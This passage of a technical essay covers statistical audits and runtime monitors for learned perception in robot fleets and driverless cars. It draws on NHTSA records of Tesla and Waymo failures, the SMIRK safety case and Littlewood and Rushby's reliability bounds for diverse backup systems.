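In a *labelling audit*, people regularly label a sample of recent frames and count the detector's errors. Suppose the example fleet's detector missed 2% of objects in the reference period and the team wants to know if that rises to 4%. The number of labelled objects it needs in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Here n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 objects. The team should expect about 23 misses in the first sample and 46 in the second. Detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 objects per period, and a rise to 2.5% about 13,800.

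The labellers should mark every object before they see the detector's boxes, because otherwise they may overlook the objects it missed. Each object should come from a separate encounter. If the team repeats the audit every month, it should use a sequential test such as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, because running a 5% test twelve times a year raises the chance of at least one false alarm well above 5%.

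An audit this size measures ordinary misses and will rarely include a hazardous misperception, which occurs once in 1,000 robot-hours. The team can make the audit more relevant to the hazard by counting only objects near the robot's planned path, but it still needs 1,140 such objects.

Estimating the miss rate requires random sampling. Suppose 10,000 objects appear in a week, 1,000 of them in frames that the onboard monitor flags. The detector misses 100 of the flagged objects and 100 of the other 9,000, so the true miss rate is 2%. An audit of flagged frames alone would give 10%. If a new fault then raises the misses in unflagged frames from 100 to 300, the true rate doubles to 4%, but the audit still gives 10%.

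Flagged frames are still worth labelling because they yield many failures per hour of work. The team can sample flagged and unflagged frames at random and weight each group's results by its share of all objects. Before the fault, this gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1.1%, or about 2%. After it, the rate in unflagged frames rises to 3.3% and the weighted total to 4%.

### New releases and new references

After a new perception release, the old release's stored scores can't be used as a reference. If the team has kept the original images, it can run the new network on them to compute new reference scores. The team can also compare the two releases on the same labelled images. In the earlier example, the new release corrected 300 errors in 10,000 images and introduced 200 others, a net gain of 100. Chance variation in the net gain is about 22 images, compared with about 29 if each release had its own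 sample of 10,000.

Old images cannot show how a release handles situations they do not contain, such as the stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed after a software release, so the team also needs a fresh audit. If it installs the new release on a random half of the robots and leaves the old one on the rest for a few weeks, the weather affects both halves alike, so a difference in miss rates is much more likely to come from the release. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires 1,140 labelled objects from each half.

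Changing the reference too readily can hide drift. If the miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month from 2%, it doubles in ten months. A team that compares each month only with the one before would need about 80,000 labelled objects per month to detect the first month's increase. The original audit should therefore remain the reference for the error rate, even when the team updates the reference for images.

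The team can adopt a new image reference once it knows the cause of a change and a random audit shows that errors are still within the limit. It can keep a separate reference for each season and compare this winter's images with last winter's. After a repair or a release, it should collect the new reference only when perception has passed its audit.

Each new reference also restarts the martingale at 1, which adds another chance of a false alarm. With a limit of 100, ten restarts can bring the total chance to as much as 10%. If the team instead starts with a limit of 200 and doubles it at each restart, the chances are at most 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, and their total never exceeds 1%.

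## What records from deployed vehicles show

Outsiders can seldom inspect the monitors in commercial vehicles, but official filings describe some of the failures on the road. Most of the cases below come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes summaries of its investigations and the recall reports that manufacturers send it. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means updating the software or limiting where the cars may drive, without bringing them to a garage.

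The filings also help show whether perception was at fault. A car that enters a closed lane may have failed to recognise the cones, or it may have recognised them and given priority to something else. A perception monitor can help only in the first case. Either fault may be years old or may have been introduced in the latest software release.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and brakes while a person supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a monitor that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver. Because the driver is the fallback, the monitor is useful only if it warns the driver early enough to act.

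NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, based on four crash reports. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and its monitor therefore failed together, in the conditions Tesla had built the monitor to handle.

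Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow it by 6 m/s². The car covers 45 metres before the driver brakes and another 75 metres while stopping. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver therefore needs a warning at least 120 metres before it, which is four seconds away at that speed. An alert in the last second leaves the driver no time to brake, so it is a miss even though the log records an alarm.

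The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day, seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it. With only nine crashes, the 95% Wilson interval for the share affected would run from 12% to 65%, even if they were a random sample of such crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

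The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A manufacturer needs labels to find both its detector's errors and the errors its monitor misses.

Even a complete list of crashes would not give a detection rate. If the monitor warns a driver about fog and the driver takes over in time, there is usually no crash to report. The nine cases therefore show that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare, fog and dust, but not how often it does.

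In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of true alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor, along with their thresholds. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

NHTSA asks about changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they affected the detection of real problems. It also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away will not notice the alert, so the change could weaken the fallback even if the monitor detected as much as before.

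Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, the case involves about 3.2 million cars and is now an "engineering analysis", the last step before NHTSA closes an investigation or moves towards a recall.

### Floodwater that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going. Waymo reports the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and describes the defect as a response that "may slow but not stop".

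Perception worked in this case. A monitor built to catch hazardous misperceptions would have correctly raised no alarm, and a more sensitive one would not have helped. The car had detected a specific hazard in its path, whereas slowing down is a sensible response to mild doubt about what the cameras show. A fleet's hazard analysis has to cover what the robot does after a correct detection as well as what it fails to detect.

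Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This in effect narrowed the ODD. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy. Until the remedy was in place, safety depended on predicting where water would collect, and those predictions could miss flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

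### School buses and a new release

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025, and deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and drove on before the lights went off. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars already had features meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

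The cars had recognised the buses, so scores based on confidence or feature distance would probably have looked normal. The error arose later, when the software predicted the other vehicle's behaviour and chose an action. It resembles the negative flips described earlier, but at the level of the whole vehicle, because the old release handled the situation correctly and the new one did not. Running both releases on the same recordings could expose such a change if the recordings contained enough school buses, but those made during the summer holidays would contain very few.

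Waymo's field monitoring found the first known event, which occurred on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate of such events and identified the cause. Waymo does not explain how its monitoring selects events for review.

Other people also noticed the fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations connected with it, the first issued three days after the first known event. A video from Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

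Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. On day 38, its safety committee decided to update the vehicles outside the normal schedule. Installation began six days later and took 12 days. The report does not give the date when anyone first reviewed the September event, so it is unclear how much of the 38 days went to detecting the fault and how much to diagnosing it. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

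The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and Waymo says its cars have had no school-bus citations since March.

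"Most" is hard to interpret without dates. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the new inquiry began nearly a year after the fix. If NHTSA's count covered that whole period and the incident rate never changed, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix. "Most" could therefore mean that the fix reduced the rate without ending the problem, if the share was just over half, or that the rate rose, if the share was 95%.

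### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Its growing fleet then encountered conditions it had seldom driven in with public passengers, including overnight closures marked with cones and temporary signs.

On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more events of this kind followed on 19 April. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these events to the cars failing to recognise the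 construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Because of that "and/or", an engineer could not tell from the report how many of the seven a perception monitor might have caught.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The recall report does not mention how Waymo learned of the events, but passengers or people working in those lanes could have reported them.

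The update that followed in June dealt with both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone, which is a mild fallback for uncertain perception. Waymo separately improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. A list of planned closures is especially useful because it does not depend on the car's sensors, so it can expose an error that they all share, but only if someone has entered the closure.

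Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. But the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

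California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers present. Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide soon afterwards and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Wilkins quotes the official description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so perception was again at least part of the problem. As of 30 November, the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

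On 19 November, the day it filed the freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall, concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The case resembles that of the simulated deer that left the radar's field of view in Antonante and colleagues' study. The car's detector cannot pick up a hidden officer, so the car has to keep track of the officer's presence and last instruction, which may still apply. A monitor that checked each frame separately would have flagged no error in the frames where the officer was hidden.

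### Time from first event to repair

For the faults whose dates Waymo disclosed, restrictions on driving usually came much sooner than repairs.

| Fault | First known event | First restriction on driving | Fix on every affected car |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | none reported | 17 November 2025 (56 days) |
| Closed freeways, spring | 11 April 2026 | 20 April or soon after | 29 June 2026 (79 days) |
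| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | same day | none when Waymo filed in May |
| Closed freeways, autumn | October 2026 | mid-November | none by 30 November |

A fleet operator can restrict where its vehicles drive with only a rough idea of where the danger lies, but to repair the fault it must find the cause, write new software, test it and install it gradually. An operator that can close a road or a district to its vehicles within hours can therefore tolerate a slower repair, as long as its monitoring shows which places to close. In the autumn, Waymo's cars kept using freeways for about six weeks after the first of the new events.

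Nor does installing an update prove that it works. Eight events in the 37 days to 6 November is one every 4.6 days on average. Suppose the update of 6 November had changed nothing, and that events occurred independently at random. The chance of three days without an event would still have been 52%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, Waymo would have needed

4.6 × ln 20 ≈ 14 days

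of normal freeway driving without an event. The next events came after three.

Two weeks without an event would have been weaker evidence than this suggests, because the events come in clusters. Five of the six Phoenix events fell on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area and the last three in November. Several cars that meet the same closure provide little more evidence than one. Two weeks without an event might mean only that no lane on the cars' usual routes was closed.

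### What the filings leave out

NHTSA's recall form has one field for the cause of a defect and another for any warning that can occur. Waymo left both blank in its reports on school buses, flooding and the spring freeway closures, though it explains some of the causes elsewhere in the forms. None of the three reports mentions an onboard anomaly detector. A detector may have raised an alarm that the car didn't act on, it may have raised no alarm, or the cars may not have had one, so these cases don't show whether the scores described earlier work on the road. Tesla's monitor does appear in the record, because it is the alleged defect.

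An accident investigation can uncover more, as when the inquiry into Uber's fatal crash revealed the one-second braking delay. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, are both examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. But investigators take up few cases, usually after a crash, so most of Waymo's school-bus and freeway events would never have reached them.

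These records omit failures that nobody noticed. Companies must legally report certain crashes, but a car that misreads a sign on an empty road leaves no victim, witness or citation. If an operator's monitoring and the public find events independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many both missed. Suppose the operator finds 30 events in a year, the public finds 20, and ten appear on both lists. The operator found half of the events that the public found. If it also found half of all events, there were 60 in total. The two lists cover 40 of them, so both missed 20.

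The two lists are rarely independent. Both the operator and the public are likely to notice a car that blocks a junction at noon, while neither may notice one that enters an empty closed lane at 3 am. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low. Even so, publishing both lists would reveal more about an operator's monitoring than current filings do. Waymo discloses only that its monitoring found the first known school-bus event, which led to no citation, and that it knows of 12 citations.

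### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Recall reports list failures without showing how much driving went well. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

This comparison is better evidence of how much harm the cars have done so far than a list of recalls. If the fleet gives half a million rides a week, the 11 closed-lane events of October and November would come to about one per 260,000 rides. The rate per freeway ride would be higher, since many rides never use a freeway.

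The crash comparison is much less useful for judging a monitor. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn freeway events, so neither could have added to its count of serious crashes. An average can obscure a new hazard even when people are hurt. A 95% reduction means five serious crashes where human drivers would have had 100. If a faulty release caused one more, the reduction would still be 94%. Construction workers in closed lanes, whose safety was California's reason for the ban, are a tiny part of what Waymo's cars encounter.

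## Monitoring evidence in the safety case before release

Operators have to argue that their robots are safe before the robots have any record on the street. If the argument relies on a monitor, the safety case must connect the monitor to a particular hazard and show how much of that hazard it removes.

### From a hazard to a claim about the monitor

Suppose the example fleet's operator is concerned about robots driving into people whom perception has missed or misplaced. The operator and its assessors agree on a limit of one unhandled hazardous misperception per 10,000 robot-hours. Perception alone produces one per 1,000 robot-hours, so the monitor and the fallback together must handle nine out of ten.

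*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides a claim of this kind in two. The guards, which are the components that check for danger, must detect when the system may leave its permitted operating region, and a recovery action must then bring it back. With learned perception, those two claims break down further:

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's target includes every error that could lead to the hazard | Hazard analysis | Nobody thought of people lying on the pavement |
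| It detects enough of those errors | Tests on kinds of failure kept out of development | Real failures are harder to detect than staged ones |
| The alarm comes in time | Delays measured on the robot's own hardware | A wet road uses up the time budget |
| The fallback makes the robot safe | Trials with perception switched off | The robot stops on a crossing |
| False alarms are tolerable | False alarms per hour, and what followed each one | Operators raise the threshold to cut their workload |

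All five claims must hold at once. For example, a monitor that detects 99% of errors does not help if its alarms come too late for braking. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's alerts came too late in this way.

### What the standards require

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York procedure for building a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Together the stages involve 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. Engineers must test the model on data that did not influence its training. They must also predict and record how its outputs will go wrong, so that other parts of the vehicle can respond.

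Hodge and colleagues place the monitor in the deployment stage and pair it with an *update strategy*, which sets out what to do immediately when an alarm sounds, how to assess the alarm's significance and how to correct its cause. Vardal and colleagues extend AMLAS so that initial development produces the network, a set of monitors and a written justification of the monitoring strategy.

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera-based perception network that cannot detect pedestrians against a low sun may be working as designed. Borg and colleagues, who used a draft of the standard, explain that engineers first analyse the consequences of each risk and then look for the conditions that trigger it. If the risk is too high, they change the system, for example by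 adding a monitor. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is mainly a defence against unknown scenarios, for which evidence is hardest to get.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case with measured indicators attached to its claims. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also calls for a structured assurance argument. None of the four documents sets a detection rate that every monitor must reach, so developers have to choose a figure and justify it.

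### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues published a complete example for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. It assists a human driver on empty country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian present. It works in four steps:

1. Radar finds an object. If the car would reach it within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a learned pedestrian detector.
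2. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an autoencoder rebuilds the part of the image around the box. SMIRK rejects the detection as out-of-distribution if the average squared error exceeds 0.004.
3. Simple rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.
4. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian (*ghost braking*), which the driver could not counteract. The autoencoder protects only against ghost braking. It runs after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot catch a miss, and whenever it wrongly flags a real pedestrian as an anomaly, it turns a correct detection into a miss.

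The requirements include the four limits below. The results come from an independent test on about 209,000 images of three human figures and two simple shapes that the networks had not seen in training.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per 100 images, within 80 m | at least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Missed pedestrians per 100 images, within 50 m | at most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
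| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% (requirement) or 3% (test table) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the autoencoder solved that problem by rejecting all the simple shapes. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this depends on which limit applies in the last row. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the results table gives the limit as 3%. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

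The autoencoder removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but also 2,762 correct ones, about nine for each false detection. All of the correct detections it removed were of pedestrians within 50 metres of the car. In an earlier test with two other human figures, it had removed 431 false detections and only 20 correct ones. In the published breakdown, about 92% of the newly rejected pedestrians were images of a single figure, a male construction worker. The autoencoder had been trained on three figures in casual and business clothes, so it presumably rejected the worker because he differed from them.

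In one sense the monitor worked as designed, since it rejected inputs unlike the training data. The problem is that SMIRK then leaves the braking to the driver. Once it has rejected an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so one false alarm can cancel emergency braking for the rest of the encounter. A driverless delivery robot would instead need to slow down for anything unfamiliar in its path.

The researchers also ran the whole SMIRK system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely slowed the car before the impact. Only four of the encounters involved the construction worker, and four runs can easily miss a fault that affects about 4% of the images of that figure. There was no ghost braking in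 13 encounters with simple shapes, or in 13 repeats with slightly altered speeds and distances. Even if those 26 runs were independent, they would be compatible with a true ghost-braking rate of up to 11%.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their safety case. SMIRK is not designed to recognise people sitting or lying on the road. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, probably because few training images showed people close to the car, so SMIRK does not use it for objects nearer than 10 metres. The only objects available to provoke ghost braking were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and objects on real roads are far more varied. The paper warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

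### How much credit a monitor earns

A safety case can give a monitor credit only for the hazard that remains after it has acted. If perception produces hazardous misperceptions at a rate λ, the remaining rate is

h = λ(1 − d·r) + a·q,

where d is the share of them that the monitor detects in time, r is the share of those alarms after which the fallback works, a is the rate of false alarms and q is the chance that a false alarm creates a new hazard.

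If hazardous misperceptions occur once per 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 90% of them, one per 10,000 hours remains unhandled, assuming that the fallback always works and false alarms do no harm. This rate exactly meets the example fleet's limit. If the monitor catches only 50% of real failures, the rate rises to one per 2,000 hours, and the fleet would have an unhandled hazardous misperception every two days instead of every ten.

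The fallback's reliability and the false alarms matter just as much. If detection is 90% but the fallback works only nine times in ten, one hazard per 5,300 hours remains. If the monitor also raises one false alarm every ten hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops a robot somewhere dangerous, that adds one hazard per 10,000 hours and brings the total to one per 3,400. Even a monitor that detected everything would leave one per 5,000 hours, so the operator could not meet the limit without improving the fallback or reducing the false alarms.

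Sampling error widens the range further. In the humanoid robot trial, the monitor's detection rate was between 79% and 94%. If the fleet's monitor had the same result, the remaining rate could be anything from one per 4,800 hours to one per 17,000, even with a perfect fallback. A cautious safety case would use one per 4,800 hours.

### Why the two failure rates cannot be multiplied

The formula works only if d is the monitor's detection rate among actual perception failures. Situations that cause perception to fail often cause the monitor to fail too, so multiplying the monitor's overall failure rate by perception's would wrongly assume that the two fail independently.

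Suppose 1% of a robot's encounters with people take place in strong glare:

| | Clear | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99% | 1% |
| Chance that perception fails | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chance that the monitor would miss the failure | 1% | 50% |

About 50 in every 100,000 encounters involve a perception failure that the monitor misses. Multiplying the overall perception failure rate (0.11%) by the monitor's miss rate averaged over all encounters (1.5%) gives only about 1.6. That estimate is too low because nearly all of the perception failures happen in glare, where the monitor is poor at detecting them. A team that staged failures evenly across ordinary encounters would measure a detection rate of 98.5%, but the monitor would detect only 54% of the failures that occur in service.

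Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the same problem in conventional software. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that they cannot be assumed to fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances that two systems fail in a given situation, and p_A and p_B are the averages of those chances, then

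P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the situations that make one system more likely to fail tend to do the same to the other. In the glare example it is about 48 per 100,000, which is thirty times the product. Engineers can rarely measure it directly, because they would need to know how both systems perform in every kind of situation.

### Simple backups that may be free of faults

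Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for one kind of design. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody expected it to be fault-free. Regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

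Their argument replaces the backup's failure rate with the probability that it has any relevant fault. Call the complex system A and the simple one B:

1. If B has no faults, the reactor shuts down whenever it should, whatever A does.
2. If B has a fault, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A fails.
3. The whole system can then fail only if A fails on this demand and B has a fault.
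4. B's design either has a fault or does not, whatever the current demand is. Once the two probabilities are known, learning that B is faulty therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail this time.

The last step makes multiplication legitimate:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that B is imperfect. The bound is cautious, since a faulty backup would normally still work some of the time.

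In practice p_A and p_B are uncertain, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes. In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect and C is one in 100,000. The total is two in 100,000, half of it from common causes. Making B more trustworthy can at most halve this total, because C remains.

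They apply similar reasoning to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F × P,

where F is the working system's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect and M covers failures of anything the two share, such as a sensor. They want such monitors to be very simple and mathematically verified, and to check conditions taken directly from the safety case.

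An incident in 2005 shows how a monitor can detect a problem and still fail the people relying on it. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the fuel computers had not moved fuel out of other tanks. A separate system generated a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

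In 1997, an Airbus A300 rolled violently during a series of stalls. Its monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, so it registered a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The readings were correct and the monitor followed its specification, but, as with SMIRK's construction worker, an unusual input led to the wrong response.

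### Whether the argument can cover a learned monitor

The product bound requires a credible chance that the monitor is perfect, meaning it would never miss a relevant failure however long it operated. A single observed miss rules that out. The monitor in the humanoid trial missed seven of 63 anomalies, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound becomes M + F. A safety case therefore cannot use this argument to claim credit for a learned monitor with a known miss, even if the monitor catches nine failures in ten.

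Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, also limit the product bound to backups simple enough to be possibly perfect. They then consider a "quasi-perfect" backup, so reliable that it would probably never fail in its working life. A monitor that misses one failure in ten falls far short of that standard too.

Verifying the software around the score does not help either. Engineers may be able to prove that an alarm sounds whenever feature distance exceeds 9, but they cannot prove that feature distance exceeds 9 whenever perception has missed a child. Littlewood and Rushby make this distinction for monitors in general. How well a monitored condition matches the event of interest varies between situations, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability. A learned monitor can still earn credit through a detection rate measured on relevant failures,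 but the multiplication shortcut does not apply.

The argument suits simpler guards better. *Safety Case Templates* recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, because it could make their behaviour impossible to verify and they need more assurance than the learned sensor does. A delivery robot that travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², for example, needs about 1.1 metres to stop. Like the industrial robot described earlier, it could use a laser scanner and brake whenever anything appears within 1.5 metres in the strip directly ahead. That rule needs no trained network, and engineers could plausibly claim that its logic has no faults. It would not prevent collisions with cars on a crossing, or with a child who runs into the robot's side. A car at 15 m/s would need the same check to work at more than 22 metres, where the scanner may also pick up a bend in the road, a sign or a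 parked vehicle. The car would need the learned network again to decide which of these matters.

### Doubts about learned monitors, and the replies

The most fundamental doubt is whether testing can make up for a lack of understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. Traditional assurance also depends on engineers knowing in detail how a critical component behaves, which they don't for a trained network. Their *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) outlines the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by learned perception. On this view, a learned monitor adds another component with the same weakness, and it may share the detector's training data and camera.

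One answer is that many robots need only modest claims. A limit of one event per 10,000 hours is far less strict than the one per billion hours required of the most critical aircraft functions. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing strong evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands. But the tests must present situations with the same frequency as in real operation, and the testers must be able to recognise a wrong result. Drift breaks the first condition. The evidence can therefore support a detection rate for the streets and seasons sampled before release, but it is much weaker for the changes that a drift monitor is meant to detect.

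Another answer is to make the monitor's reasoning readable. Salvi and colleagues group operating conditions into clusters that people can inspect, such as a city street on a clear day with a certain image contrast. For each cluster, they estimate how often perception errs and add a margin for sampling error. If the detector was wrong on 2% of 400 images in a cluster, a 95% margin would raise the figure in the safety case to about 3.4%. An assessor can question whether such a cluster is too broad, which would be very hard to do with a list of 500 feature values. But a readable estimate can still be wrong. If a cluster contains no images of children in costumes, its error rate doesn't measure how well the detector recognizes them.

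The most convincing reply is to concede much of the doubt and rely less on the learned monitor. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to focus on the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". For a delivery fleet, that could mean lower speeds, fewer crossings and a simple guard that stops the robot wherever stopping is enough.

Suppose the laser guard can handle 85% of the example fleet's hazardous misperceptions, with a 1% chance that its design is faulty. By Littlewood and Rushby's bound, at most 0.0085 of these events per 1,000 hours go unhandled, excluding failures of the scanner itself. The other 15% depend on the learned monitor. If it catches only half of them and the fallback works, another 0.075 per 1,000 hours go unhandled. The total is about one per 12,000 hours, within the limit of one per 10,000, even though the monitor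 is no better than the weak one in the earlier calculation. The rest of the limit allows only about one event per 60,000 hours from false alarms and scanner failures, such as rain on the scanner's window.

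## Keeping the safety case valid during operation

The last design in the previous section left about one unhandled hazardous misperception per 12,000 robot-hours. The operator calculated that figure before release, from rates measured on particular streets in particular months. Data from working robots can show whether those rates still hold and whether the hazard analysis left anything out.

A fleet can operate without accidents while its safety margins shrink. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) calls this *practical drift*, which comes from people relaxing safeguards rather than from changes in the surroundings. Its hypothetical example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. In tests before release, the step that disconnects faulty perception worked 24 times out of 32 (75%). The operator later delays disconnection to clear the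 runway faster, and the step fails in four of ten runs. Adding these runs to the earlier tests lowers the step's estimated reliability to 71%. The runway markings are also hidden more often than expected, and the calculated chance of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. When the operator relaxes emergency braking too, that chance reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. A delivery operator who raises an alarm threshold to reduce staff workload could cause the same kind of drift.

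### Safety performance indicators

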